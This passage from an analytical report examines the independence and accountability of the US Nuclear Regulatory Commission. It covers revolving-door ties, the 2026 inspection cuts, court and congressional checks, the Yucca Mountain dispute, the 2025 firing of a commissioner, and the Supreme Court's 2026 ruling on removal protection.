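Some people move between the NRC and the companies it regulates. According to Power Magazine, Chairman Ho Nieh was once a resident inspector and later became an executive at Southern Nuclear, which runs the Vogtle plant, before returning to the NRC as a commissioner. Two former chairmen, Dale Klein and Kristine Svinicki, joined the board of Southern Nuclear's parent, Southern Company. But two others, Gregory Jaczko and Allison Macfarlane, became prominent critics of the industry or of the agency after they left.

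These examples show that such moves happen but not that they change decisions. An official who hopes for an industry job might treat a future employer leniently, or might build a reputation for toughness and expertise that makes companies want to hire them. The pool of people who understand reactors is also small, so the NRC would lose some of its best candidates under a ban on moves. A proper test would compare how inspectors who later joined the industry treated a plant with how their colleagues treated the same plant. Nobody seems to have done this for the NRC.

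### The safety record and the inspection cuts of 2026

No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then. Even if they melted down at the worldwide historical rate, about once per 4,000 reactor-years, there would be about a one in three chance of no meltdowns in that period.

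Less serious events are common enough to show a trend. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell found in *Learning by Accident?* (1996) that the risk of unplanned outages fell in the years after the accident. King reports that the yearly number of "precursors", events or faults that could have led toward core damage, fell by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2024. Sudden reactor shutdowns have been about half as frequent since 2020 as in the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. Operating plants have clearly become safer, but it is much harder to say why, because the NRC's reforms, INPO and better equipment all arrived over the same decades.

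In March 2026 the commission used these trends to justify cutting baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, which would leave about 1,250 hours a year at a typical site. President Trump had ordered it in 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. The commissioners cut engineering inspections more than the staff had recommended. The staff proposed a single yearly inspection that would reduce the average from 280 to 175 hours, but at Nieh's urging the commission chose one every three years, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC will also eventually let companies run the mock attacks that test their guards, while it only observes.

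The NRC argues that many inspections find very little. But a company that knows an inspection is coming can prepare for it, so a low number of findings does not prove that the inspection is useless. Former commissioner Stephen Burns told Nilsen that the reduction was not "evil" in itself but that the agency had to check whether it had done the right thing. That will be harder now because the commission also raised the threshold for recording minor findings, so recorded violations will probably fall even if plants get no safer. Several White findings together also no longer move a plant from the second column to the third, and White findings that the owner identifies no longer count toward any column. The last change has a reasonable purpose, which is to reward owners for reporting their own problems.

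### Too lenient and too strict at once

Part of the apparent contradiction comes from treating strictness and safety as the same thing. Nichols and Wildavsky argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new safety device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create new dangers. An agency can therefore demand a lot of equipment and paperwork and still overlook an important risk. But this does not explain why the NRC would ask a new applicant for more and more analysis yet accept a delay at Davis-Besse.

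One explanation is that officials fear blame. An official who approves a reactor that later melts down can expect hearings in Congress and a ruined career, but nobody investigates the official when a company gives up on a new reactor. Officials therefore have a strong reason to ask for one more analysis of a new design. Fear of blame should make them cautious about operating plants too, so it can't explain Davis-Besse by itself. Closing a running plant has immediate, visible costs, while the danger of keeping it open usually stays hidden. Officials may simply avoid whichever mistake people would notice first, though that explanation can fit almost any decision after the fact.

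Another explanation is that established companies benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. By this reasoning, owners of existing reactors would want lenient inspections of their own plants and strict licensing for everyone else. The backfit rule fits this pattern, since it protects approved plants from many new requirements. However, most applicants for the large reactors of the 2000s were utilities that already had nuclear plants, and their reviews also took years. The industry's trade association has also campaigned for cheaper and faster licensing. Strict licensing gives owners little protection from competition, because a competitor can build a gas plant without NRC approval.

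The third possibility is that different parts of the agency face different pressures. Staff who review a new design risk little by asking another round of questions, and the applicant pays for their time by the hour. Inspectors deal with the same company for years and need its cooperation to learn what is happening inside the plant. Cohen's 1979 study of construction permits, which Benson summarizes, found that delays came mainly from the NRC staff's uncertainty about safety and much less from opponents' legal maneuvers.

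Davis-Besse complicates this explanation, because the office that drafted and then dropped the shutdown order was also responsible for reviewing reactor licenses. The kind of decision may matter more than which office makes it. A company that wants a new license has to show that its reactor is safe, but the NRC has to justify an order that closes a running one. If nobody is sure whether a reactor is safe, a new license is delayed, while a reactor that is already running stays open. This difference would produce both complaints without any capture, and it fits Bell's finding that the staff wanted proof before acting.

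The explanations predict different things, so better evidence could help to separate them.

| Test | Fear of blame | Protection of established firms | Different pressures within the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A near-accident at an operating plant | The NRC becomes stricter with everyone | Newcomers face most of the new demands | The NRC changes mainly the kind of work that failed |
| An existing owner and a newcomer propose similar reactors | Similar reviews | An easier review for the existing owner | Similar reviews |
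| An inspector transfers to licensing | Little change in behavior | Little change in behavior | The inspector demands more proof than before |

The limited evidence favors the last explanation, with some role for blame. After Davis-Besse, the NRC mostly changed how it inspected plants and judged their owners, and utilities with decades of nuclear experience did not get quick licenses in the 2000s. Gordon and Hafer's results suggest that corporate pressure increased the leniency at some plants, but they do not cover new reactors.

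Researchers may soon be able to run the transfer test. When the commission cut inspections in March 2026, it told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for work in licensing, where the agency now needs more people. Researchers could compare the questions these inspectors ask applicants with those longtime reviewers ask. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because the White House and technology investors have been pressing the whole agency to move faster since 2025.

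## Congress, courts and the inspector general as checks

While the president could not freely dismiss the NRC's commissioners, the main outside checks on them were Congress, the courts and government auditors. People who called the agency unaccountable thought these checks were weak. Congress originally had a very strong check, a committee that supervised the AEC so closely that the two sometimes seemed to run the program together.

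### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In 1946, Congress created the AEC and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could write legislation. Every bill on atomic energy went to it. If the House and Senate passed different versions, members of the same committee negotiated the compromise.

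The AEC had to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase that President Carter's 1980 plan later applied to the NRC chairman's duty to the other commissioners. Most of Congress learned much less. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had, and found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

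The committee could also intervene before the AEC acted. From 1951, the AEC had to submit any plan to share restricted atomic data with another country and then wait 30 days, which gave Congress time to block it. Later laws extended this requirement to other decisions, such as long-term electricity contracts. The threat of a veto was often enough to influence the AEC. The committee's senators also held the confirmation hearings for AEC commissioners, and they approved John McCone as chairman in 1958 only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency. Even a member of the committee, Representative Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of who was responsible for which decisions.

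The Joint Committee had real control, but it mostly used it to promote nuclear power. Its members wanted reactors built and pressed a cautious AEC to expand its programs. They also fought the AEC when it withheld information from them, most bitterly under Lewis Strauss in the 1950s. By the 1970s some members had doubts about safety, and in 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it in September 1977. Under *42 USC 2258*, references to the Joint Committee now mean whichever House and Senate committees have jurisdiction.

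### What Congress could do after 1977

None of those committees can block an NRC decision. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive action by its own vote and must pass a law instead. That requires both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each. In 2019 and 2024, Congress passed laws to push the NRC toward faster licensing, but it cannot do this for every disputed decision.

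Congress has more immediate control over the NRC's money. Although the industry pays most of the NRC's costs through fees, the agency can spend only what Congress appropriates. When Congress let the funding lapse, the NRC announced that it had shut down except for certain activities, including critical safety work and progress on tasks in President Trump's 2025 order.

The Senate can also refuse to confirm commissioners for another term. Jeff Baran, who had dissented from the 2019 rule on Fukushima measures, left in 2023 because the Senate never voted on his renomination. A commissioner who wants to stay therefore has some reason to consider senators' views, but only near the end of the five-year term.

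Most other oversight comes after the NRC has made a decision. Committees can call the commissioners to hearings, and the 1974 Act requires the NRC to report accidents and other "abnormal occurrences" to Congress. A hostile hearing may be unpleasant for commissioners, but it does not require them to change their votes.

### How much the courts left to the agency

In the 1960s a Miami resident named Paul Siegel asked the AEC to consider whether Cuba might bomb the reactors planned at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of the city. The AEC refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. McGowan (1968), writing for the court in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*, called the Atomic Energy Act "virtually unique" in giving the agency such broad responsibility with so few instructions on how to use it. He saw the Joint Committee, which kept Congress in constant touch with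 the new industry, as evidence that Congress knew this. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 but left the Act just as broad.

The Supreme Court limited judges' role further in *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). The AEC had written a general rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, including the waste, so that licensing boards would not have to study them for each plant. The appeals court threw out the part on waste, mainly because the environmental group that sued had been unable to cross-examine witnesses. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot demand more procedures than Congress has required, because agencies would otherwise hold something like a trial every time to be safe. The Court added that Congress had decided to try nuclear energy and had set up a review process in which courts "play only a limited role".

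The same rule came back to the Court five years later. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that buried waste would never escape, though it admitted this was uncertain. O'Connor (1983) upheld the assumption for a unanimous Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. When an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", she wrote, a court must generally be "at its most deferential". She also had two other reasons, which lawyers often leave out when they quote that phrase. The NRC was using the assumption for a limited purpose, and it had made other figures in the same table deliberately pessimistic.

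The agency could still lose in court, as the AEC did over Calvert Cliffs in 1971 and the NRC did over the backfit rule in 1987. In 2012 the appeals court in Washington found that the NRC had not studied what would happen if nobody ever built a permanent repository for used fuel. The NRC then put off final decisions on reactor licenses for about two years while it studied the question. The courts have been a fairly strong check on whether the agency followed the law and a weak one on whether its technical judgments were right.

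Until 2024, courts also had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a rule known as *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what a law means. This could matter a lot in disputes over whether the NRC has a particular power, such as licensing the private waste store in Texas. It probably matters less for safety standards, since Congress can still leave a term like "adequate protection" for an agency to define. The ruling also did not end the deference courts give to an agency's scientific predictions under *Baltimore Gas*.

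The breadth of the Act also allowed the president to influence the NRC. In April 1977 Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely postpone recycling plutonium from used reactor fuel, because the technology could help other countries make bombs. The NRC was then considering whether to allow recycling, and one group of companies had nearly finished a plant for it in South Carolina. After inviting public comment, the NRC halted its proceedings in December, partly out of "substantial deference" to the president on foreign policy. The appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the decision in *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Adams, 1979). Carter could not have fired a commissioner for refusing, but he got what he wanted by asking publicly and giving a reason that the law allowed the NRC to consider.

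### Auditors, open records and dissenting staff

The NRC has had an inspector general under federal law since 1989. The president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent, and the commissioners cannot stop an investigation. The reports on Davis-Besse and on Jaczko embarrassed the agency, but an inspector general can only recommend changes. The president can also dismiss an inspector general after giving Congress notice and reasons, so the office is more independent of the commission than of the White House. GAO works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head, but GAO cannot give the NRC orders either.

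The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 generally requires the commissioners to deliberate in public, with exceptions for subjects such as security and personnel. Three commissioners therefore cannot easily discuss a problem in private, which gives them another reason to vote in writing. Anyone can request NRC records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can often withhold drafts and advice that preceded a decision.

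NRC employees who disagree with a decision can refuse to sign the document and attach their reasons, or they can file a formal dissent for a panel to review. Managers still make the final decision. These procedures are useful mainly because they leave a written record that an inspector general or a congressional committee can use later.

### Yucca Mountain

Congress, the courts and the inspector general all acted as checks in the dispute over Yucca Mountain, the proposed burial site in Nevada for used reactor fuel and weapons waste. Congress made it the only candidate in 1987. In 2002 President George W. Bush approved it and Nevada formally objected, but Congress overrode the objection. The Department of Energy applied to the NRC in June 2008 for permission to build the repository. The law gave the NRC three years to approve or reject the application, or four if it explained the delay.

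Barack Obama had opposed the Yucca Mountain site in his 2008 campaign. The Congressional Research Service's *Closing Yucca Mountain* describes how his administration tried to end the project by no longer asking Congress for money, appointing a commission to study alternatives, and, in March 2010, asking the NRC's licensing board to let it withdraw the application for good. The board refused, and its decision stood because the NRC's commissioners split evenly on whether to overturn it.

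The work stopped anyway. The Department of Energy closed its Yucca Mountain office in September 2010, and Jaczko told the NRC staff the next month to close their technical review. According to GAO's *Commercial Nuclear Waste*, the department said that the project was unworkable and that other solutions could win broader support, but it cited no technical or safety problem with the site. Little of the project remained by the time GAO published that report in April 2011. GAO later found that the two agencies had mostly finished dismantling the project before the NRC formally suspended its hearing that September.

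South Carolina and Washington State, which were storing weapons waste meant for Nevada, had been suing alongside other parties since 2010. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said it would probably have to order the NRC to act if the agency missed its deadline. A year later, after the deadline had passed, the judges held off again to give Congress time to settle the matter. Congress passed nothing, and in August 2013 the court voted two to one to order the NRC to resume work.

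Kavanaugh (2013), then an appeals court judge, wrote in *In re Aiken County* that the NRC was "simply flouting the law". The statute required a decision, and the agency still had $11.1 million for the work. The NRC argued that the money would not be enough to finish, that Congress was unlikely to provide more, and that its recent refusals to do so showed it wanted the work to stop. Kavanaugh replied that Congress often funds long projects in stages, that an agency cannot break a law because of a guess about future budgets, and that Congress could change the law if it wanted to end the review.

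Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented, arguing that courts should not order an agency to do "a useless thing". He expected the NRC to spend the $11.1 million unpacking its boxes and packing them up again. The NRC had requested $99.1 million for the last year in which it expected the case to move forward, so $11.1 million would pay for about six weeks at that rate. The hearing still had 288 contentions to resolve.

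After a court ruled on its review of the Yucca Mountain repository, the NRC told its staff in November 2013 to finish the safety evaluation (NRC, 2013). The staff completed it in January 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service, they concluded that the repository would meet the NRC's standards once the government took further steps such as acquiring land and water rights. Ferguson (2013), one of the people who had sued, had argued in *Court Finally Rules on Yucca Mountain's NRC License Review* that the available money would at least pay for publishing the safety findings. But it could not pay for the hearing, which the NRC must complete before it can decide on the application. The NRC's *High-Level Waste Disposal* page shows that the hearing had still not restarted by April 2026, almost 15 years after the original deadline.

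| Who acted | Time after Jaczko's October 2010 instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | 6 months | Congress learned that the Energy Department had cited no safety reason |
| Inspector general | 8 months | Congress and the public learned how Jaczko had closed the review |
| Appeals court | 34 months | The staff finished the safety evaluation |
| Congress | No funding since | The hearing has not resumed |

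Of these checks, only the court made the NRC do something it had decided not to do. It could do so because Congress had given the agency an unusually specific duty with a deadline. In the plutonium case, which involved no such deadline, the judges let the NRC stop. The inspector general's report had less direct effect, although Judge Raymond Randolph relied on it in a separate opinion, where he accused Jaczko of "a systematic campaign of noncompliance".

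Obama got most of what he wanted without removing anyone from the commission. His Energy Department was the applicant for the repository license, he wrote the budget request, and he had chosen the chairman. He also needed help in Congress, and the Senate provided it. Under Majority Leader Harry Reid of Nevada, it refused the $25 million that the House had voted to give the department for the project for fiscal year 2012. President Trump could not revive the project without Congress, which did not provide the money he requested in 2017 to restart the licensing. The NRC has received no new funds for the review since fiscal year 2011.

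The commission's independence made some difference. With one more vote, the commissioners could have let the department withdraw the application, and the staff might then have had no work for the court to order resumed. Because they did not allow the withdrawal, the application is still pending.

### Explaining a decision and taking orders

Accountability can mean that officials must explain their decisions afterward, and face a court or a hostile committee if the explanation is poor. By this standard the NRC was more accountable than its critics suggested. The commissioners publish their votes, auditors can examine the agency's files, and people with standing can sue. Kavanaugh cited an opinion in which Justice Stephen Breyer argued that judicial review matters more for independent agencies because voters have less control over them. The main weakness of these checks was that they were slow.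 It took almost three years of litigation to restart a review that Jaczko had stopped with one instruction.

Accountability can also mean that elected officials have the power to tell the agency what to decide. The Joint Committee nearly had that power over the AEC, but nobody had it over the NRC after 1977. Presidents could make requests, propose budgets and replace the chairman, but they could not order three commissioners to vote a certain way and dismiss them for refusing.

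People who objected to the commissioners' removal protection generally had this second meaning in mind, as the Kemeny Commission did when it proposed a single administrator without that protection. Better audits or faster lawsuits would not have satisfied them. Intervenors and Jaczko's colleagues mostly wanted information and a chance to contest decisions, and more presidential control might not have given them either. If Obama could have directed the commissioners' votes in 2010, the Energy Department could probably have withdrawn its application within months, and the NRC staff might never have published their conclusion that the site could meet the safety standards.

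## The firing of a commissioner and the end of removal protection

On June 13, 2025, the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chairman, by email. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) reports that no president had fired a sitting NRC commissioner before. A year later the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason, and the same almost certainly applies to NRC commissioners.

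### The email to Christopher Hanson

Trent Morse, the deputy director for presidential personnel, signed the email, which dismissed Hanson "effective immediately" and thanked him for his service (Behr, 2025, *White House fires NRC commissioner*) but gave no reason. President Trump had appointed Hanson in 2020. President Biden made him chairman in 2021 and reappointed him in 2024 for a term ending in 2029. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he made David Wright chairman, and Hanson stayed on as an ordinary member.

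Hanson said the following Monday that the president had fired him "without cause, contrary to existing law and longstanding precedent". Anna Kelly, a White House spokesperson, told the news site NOTUS that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". She added that the president reserved the right to remove people in the executive branch who exercise his authority. Kelly did not accuse Hanson in these remarks of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only causes for removal listed in the law.

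It is also unclear how Hanson was pursuing different goals. Stephen Burns, a former chairman, said in E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership* that Hanson had been acting in line with Congress's 2024 instructions to streamline reviews.

In Senator Patty Murray's *Murray, Whitehouse, Heinrich Statement on Trump Firing NRC Commissioner Hanson*, three Democratic senators accused Trump of overstepping his authority and pointed out that both parties had supported much of the recent nuclear reform. Ed Lyman predicted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025) that the loss of Hanson would "imperil the public from coast to coast". The departure of one commissioner out of five is weak support for that prediction. The American Nuclear Society (2025), which wants more reactors, warned more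 narrowly that arbitrary removals create "regulatory uncertainty" and could delay new plants. This objection is easier to defend, because a company that spends a decade developing a reactor needs some confidence that the rules will outlast the current president.

Hanson did not challenge his removal, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026). He might well have won in a lower court, since the Supreme Court's 1935 precedent still protected him. But in May 2025, the Supreme Court had let Trump keep fired members of two federal employment boards out of office while their lawsuits continued (*Trump v. Wilcox*). Hanson would probably have spent most of a lawsuit off the commission too.

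### How the majority changed

The firing did not immediately give the president a Republican majority, because two Republican seats also became vacant that summer. Wright was off the commission for most of July, until the Senate reconfirmed him, and Annie Caputo resigned a few days after he returned.

| Period | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 13, 2025 | Wright, Caputo | Hanson, Crowell, Marzano |
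| Rest of June | Wright, Caputo | Crowell, Marzano |
| Most of July | Caputo | Crowell, Marzano |
| August to early December | Wright | Crowell, Marzano |
| From December 4 | Wright, Nieh | Crowell, Marzano |
| From December 22 | Wright, Nieh, Weaver | Crowell, Marzano |

For four months the commission had only the three members it needed for a quorum, and two of them were Democrats. Ho Nieh then took a seat with a term ending in June 2029, evidently Hanson's. Douglas Weaver took Caputo's seat, which had six months left in its term, and in June 2026 he began a new term that runs to 2031, as the NRC (2026) announced. Trump made Nieh chairman on January 8, 2026, five weeks after Nieh joined the commission. The same five people appear to be serving in December 2026.

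If Hanson had stayed, the commission would have had three Democrats until Bradley Crowell's term ends on June 30, 2027, unless one of them left early. By firing him, Trump gained a Republican majority about 18 months sooner. The staggered terms were supposed to delay such a shift.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Seila Law*

The Constitution has rules for appointing senior officials but none for removing them, apart from impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster in Oregon, the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss officials who carry out the laws and does not need the Senate's consent.

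Nine years later the Court made an exception. William Humphrey was a conservative member of the FTC, which polices unfair business practices. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted his own people there and asked Humphrey to resign. When Humphrey refused, Roosevelt fired him without citing any of the three causes for removal in the law. Humphrey died soon afterward, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

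The Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It reasoned that the FTC did not use the president's executive power, but acted partly like a legislature when it filled in the details of a law and partly like a court when it judged complaints against companies. The Court called these functions "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and held that Congress could protect the people who performed them. It added that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". Congress relied on this ruling when it created many later commissions, and it gave the NRC's members the same protection in 1974.

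The Court gradually abandoned the reasoning but kept the result. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it acknowledged that the FTC's powers in 1935 would now count as at least partly executive. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down removal protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Court extended that ruling in 2021 to the single director of the agency that regulates housing finance. Both times it left the precedent for commissions in place, and in *Seila Law* Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by having several members lead the consumer agency. For the next few years, the NRC's removal protection therefore depended on its having five commissioners rather than one administrator.

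### The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the government to let her return to work. On September 22 the Supreme Court suspended that order and agreed to hear the case before the appeals court had decided it (*Trump v. Slaughter*, 2025). The Court ruled against her 6–3 on June 29, 2026.

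In his majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can carry out every law alone, so other officials have to use that power on the president's behalf. If the president cannot dismiss them, Roberts argued, they can use it against the president's wishes, and voters can no longer hold the president responsible. He also relied on a 1789 debate in the first Congress, where James Madison persuaded his colleagues that the power to remove department heads already belonged to the president.

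The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides whether they have broken the law and takes them to court. Roberts considered all of this to be executive power, and the majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. He rejected the idea that a protected agency escapes politics, because when the president loses influence over an agency, Congress tends to gain it. For support he quoted an academic article that Elena Kagan, who dissented in this case, wrote before she became a justice.

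The NRC also writes binding rules, investigates companies and decides cases, and it can order a plant to shut down. The Court ruled only on the FTC, so the NRC's removal protection is still in the U.S. Code. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) describes the protection at the NRC and similar agencies as vulnerable to challenge. Ari Peskoe, a Harvard energy lawyer, made a similar point about the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026). A fired NRC commissioner could still sue but would have to show that licensing reactors is less executive than the FTC's policing of business practices, and that argument seems hopeless.

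Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued in dissent that the Constitution leaves the choice to Congress and the president, who had created protected commissions together for well over a century. She put the management of nuclear energy first among the functions they had chosen to keep at a distance from party politics, and she named the NRC among the agencies now likely to come under the president's control. In her view, accountability to the president is valuable, but so are stability and impartiality, and elected officials are better placed than judges to balance them. She also pointed out that the old law already let the president dismiss commissioners who did the job badly, and the ruling extended that power to those who did it well.

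The dissenters had the better argument on precedent, since Congress had relied on a unanimous decision for 90 years when designing agencies. But the majority was right that the 1935 reasoning no longer made sense, because an agency that can close a power plant is carrying out the law, however a court labels it.

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Congress may protect the governors of the Federal Reserve from removal. The majority reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept free of presidential control so that politics would not interfere with monetary policy. The NRC has no predecessor from that period. Sotomayor asked why the founders' worry about political interference should protect only monetary policy, and the majority did not give a very clear answer.

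### How much protection is left

The ruling left the NRC's other safeguards in the statute, but most of them worked partly because the president could not fire commissioners freely.

A commissioner can now serve at most five years without reappointment and has no guarantee of completing the term. The fixed term still limits the president's appointments, because Trump could appoint Nieh only for the rest of an existing term, which ends in 2029. Serving a full term had already become less common before the ruling. Geiger counts only three commissioners who resigned early between 1977 and 2010, while eight of the ten who have left since then did so before their terms ended.

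The party limit has lost more of its value. A president can fire the two members from outside the majority party and leave their seats empty. Three loyal commissioners are enough for a quorum, so the commission could keep working without opposition. Trump has not done this at the NRC, where two Democrats remain in office. At the FTC he fired both Democrats, and that commission had only two of its five members when the Court ruled.

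The quorum requirement discourages mass firings, especially by a president who wants reactors licensed quickly. If a president dismissed three NRC commissioners at once, the other two could not approve a rule or a contested license until the Senate confirmed a third. The president could not fill the vacancies with acting commissioners, because the law on temporary appointments excludes members of commissions like the NRC.

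Senate confirmation is therefore a stronger safeguard than the terms or the party limit. The Senate took almost four months to confirm Nieh, by 66 votes to 32 (Breakthrough Institute (2026)). A Senate controlled by the other party could refuse unqualified or extreme nominees, and a president who wanted to fire a commissioner would have to consider whether the Senate would confirm a replacement. But the Senate cannot prevent the president from firing a sitting commissioner, and it has little leverage when the president's party controls it.

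Court review may now be the strongest protection. After the ruling, agencies must still give reasons for their decisions, and a judge can still overturn a rule that ignores the evidence. The risk of being overturned probably helped keep the linear no-threshold model in the July 2026 radiation proposal. But the White House had reviewed the draft, so the proposal does not prove that the commissioners were still willing to contradict the president.

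Courts are a much weaker check when an agency decides not to act. They rarely review a decision to skip an inspection or leave a plant running, though Davis-Besse showed how much can depend on such a decision. If a president fired a commissioner for wanting to close a plant, and the remaining commissioners let it run, a court might have nothing to overturn.

The threat of dismissal could also influence licensing cases. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote in *Myers* that a president might not be entitled to control how an official decides a particular case, but could dismiss the official over the decision afterward. A commissioner hearing a license dispute will presumably know this before voting.

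The ruling may also affect the NRC's staff. The majority did not overrule older precedents that still protect civil servants. But Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that parts of the opinion are "exceptionally broad" and could eventually reach ordinary federal employees. Weaker protection for the staff could matter more for safety than the commissioners' loss of protection, because the staff do most of the technical work.

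### Democratic control or a lost safety check

Roberts's argument about democracy applies well to value judgments such as the NRC's safety goals, which voters had no direct way to reject. Voters will also blame the president for a power shortage or a nuclear accident, whoever made the decision, so it seems reasonable to give the president some control. A president can also use the new power to improve safety, for instance by firing commissioners who ignore warnings about a dangerous plant.

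Nieh defended a close relationship with the White House even before the ruling. In June 2026 he said that the NRC agreed with the administration about faster licensing but was not compromising on safety. "Independence does not mean isolation," he told an energy conference (Acharya, 2026). A regulator can share a president's goals without taking orders, but agreement is harder to distinguish from obedience when the president can dismiss anyone who stops agreeing.

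Elections are a poor check on nuclear safety because accidents are rare. If all 94 American reactors were exactly at the NRC's limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years, the chance of at least one damaged core during a four-year presidential term would be about 3.7 percent. If looser regulation doubled the risk at every plant, the chance would rise to about 7.2 percent. More than nine times out of ten, a president who allowed this would finish the term without an accident, and voters would have seen faster licensing and lower costs. A later president would probably face the consequences.

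Voters also need to know what the president did and why. Roberts argued that when power is exercised badly, the people know "whom to blame". Voters know who fired Hanson, but the White House never named a decision of his that it objected to, so they cannot judge whether it had a good reason. Carter had to persuade commissioners in public over plutonium recycling, and a president who can fire them has less need to do so.

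The threat of dismissal can influence commissioners even if no one else is fired. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, told Clark and colleagues that FERC resisted Trump's first-term efforts to favor coal in electricity markets, but that she strongly doubted it would do so again. A commissioner who gives in to the threat is unlikely to admit it, so outsiders will struggle to measure how much the ruling has changed.

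The case for presidential control is strongest for general policy, such as how much risk the public should accept. It is weakest for decisions about individual plants, because a president may owe a favor to the company that owns one or may have promised to open it by a certain date. The majority's rule applies to both, so the president can fire a commissioner over the safety goals or over a single license without giving a reason.

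Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worried that presidents had also gained control of the commissions' broad powers, which he doubted Congress would have granted if it had known this would happen. A president can now pressure the NRC's commissioners over what counts as adequate protection. Congress could take back that judgment by writing a risk limit into the Atomic Energy Act. But as Gorsuch pointed out, a president who wants to keep such powers can veto a bill that takes them back, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to recover powers it gave away by a simple majority.

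## Presidential direction of the agency since 2025

President Trump has fired only one NRC commissioner. Most of his influence over the agency has come by other means, which he began using more than a year before the Supreme Court ended removal protection. He has ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, the White House reviews its draft rules, and Energy Department officials help steer the rewrite from inside the agency.

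### White House review of draft rules

In February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which requires the NRC to send each significant draft rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, before publishing it. Cabinet departments have had to do this since 1993, but independent commissions had been exempt.

The NRC used to publish the commissioners' votes on a draft rule, with their reasons. NPR's *Trump tightens control of independent agency overseeing nuclear safety* reports that the commissioners now vote in closed session and send the draft to OIRA, which has up to 90 days to review and change it. The public first sees the draft after the NRC and OIRA have agreed on it. After public comment, the NRC revises the rule and OIRA reviews it again.

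NPR reported that the votes would become public when the rule was final. According to Bowen and Ponangi, one former official at the February 2026 Columbia University meeting expected the NRC to withhold them for 20 or 25 years as internal deliberations. Either way, outsiders can compare a proposed rule with the final one but not with the draft the commissioners first approved, so they cannot tell which parts came from the White House.

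The NRC told Camacho that the president decides if it and OIRA cannot agree. A participant in the Columbia meeting thought the law made this harder than it sounds, because a majority of the commissioners would have to approve any compromise the chairman negotiated with the budget office, and if they refused, the draft would go back and forth. The president cannot adopt an NRC rule himself, but he can hold back a draft and, since June 2026, dismiss commissioners who resist. One person familiar with the exchanges told Camacho that OIRA wanted "no daylight" between the White House and the NRC, and if that is right, most disagreements will be settled before they become public.

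OIRA's reviews concentrate on costs and benefits. Such reviews could improve rules that go beyond adequate protection, such as a requirement for filters, but the NRC is not allowed to consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists asked NPR who at the White House had the technical knowledge for a substantive review.

The review has also slowed rules that the president wanted quickly. OIRA has taken an average of 70 days to review each NRC draft, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Two reviews of that length take up about a quarter of the 18 months that Trump gave the agency to rewrite its regulations. The public has had an average of about 30 days to comment on a proposal.

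Some drafts have taken much longer than average. In May 2025 the commissioners were ready to publish a proposal to regulate fusion machines separately from ordinary reactors. Camacho reported that the draft went to the White House in July and was still there in mid-February 2026. OIRA has also reviewed routine measures, such as the annual fee rule and certificates for the casks that hold used fuel.

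### The order to rewrite the regulations

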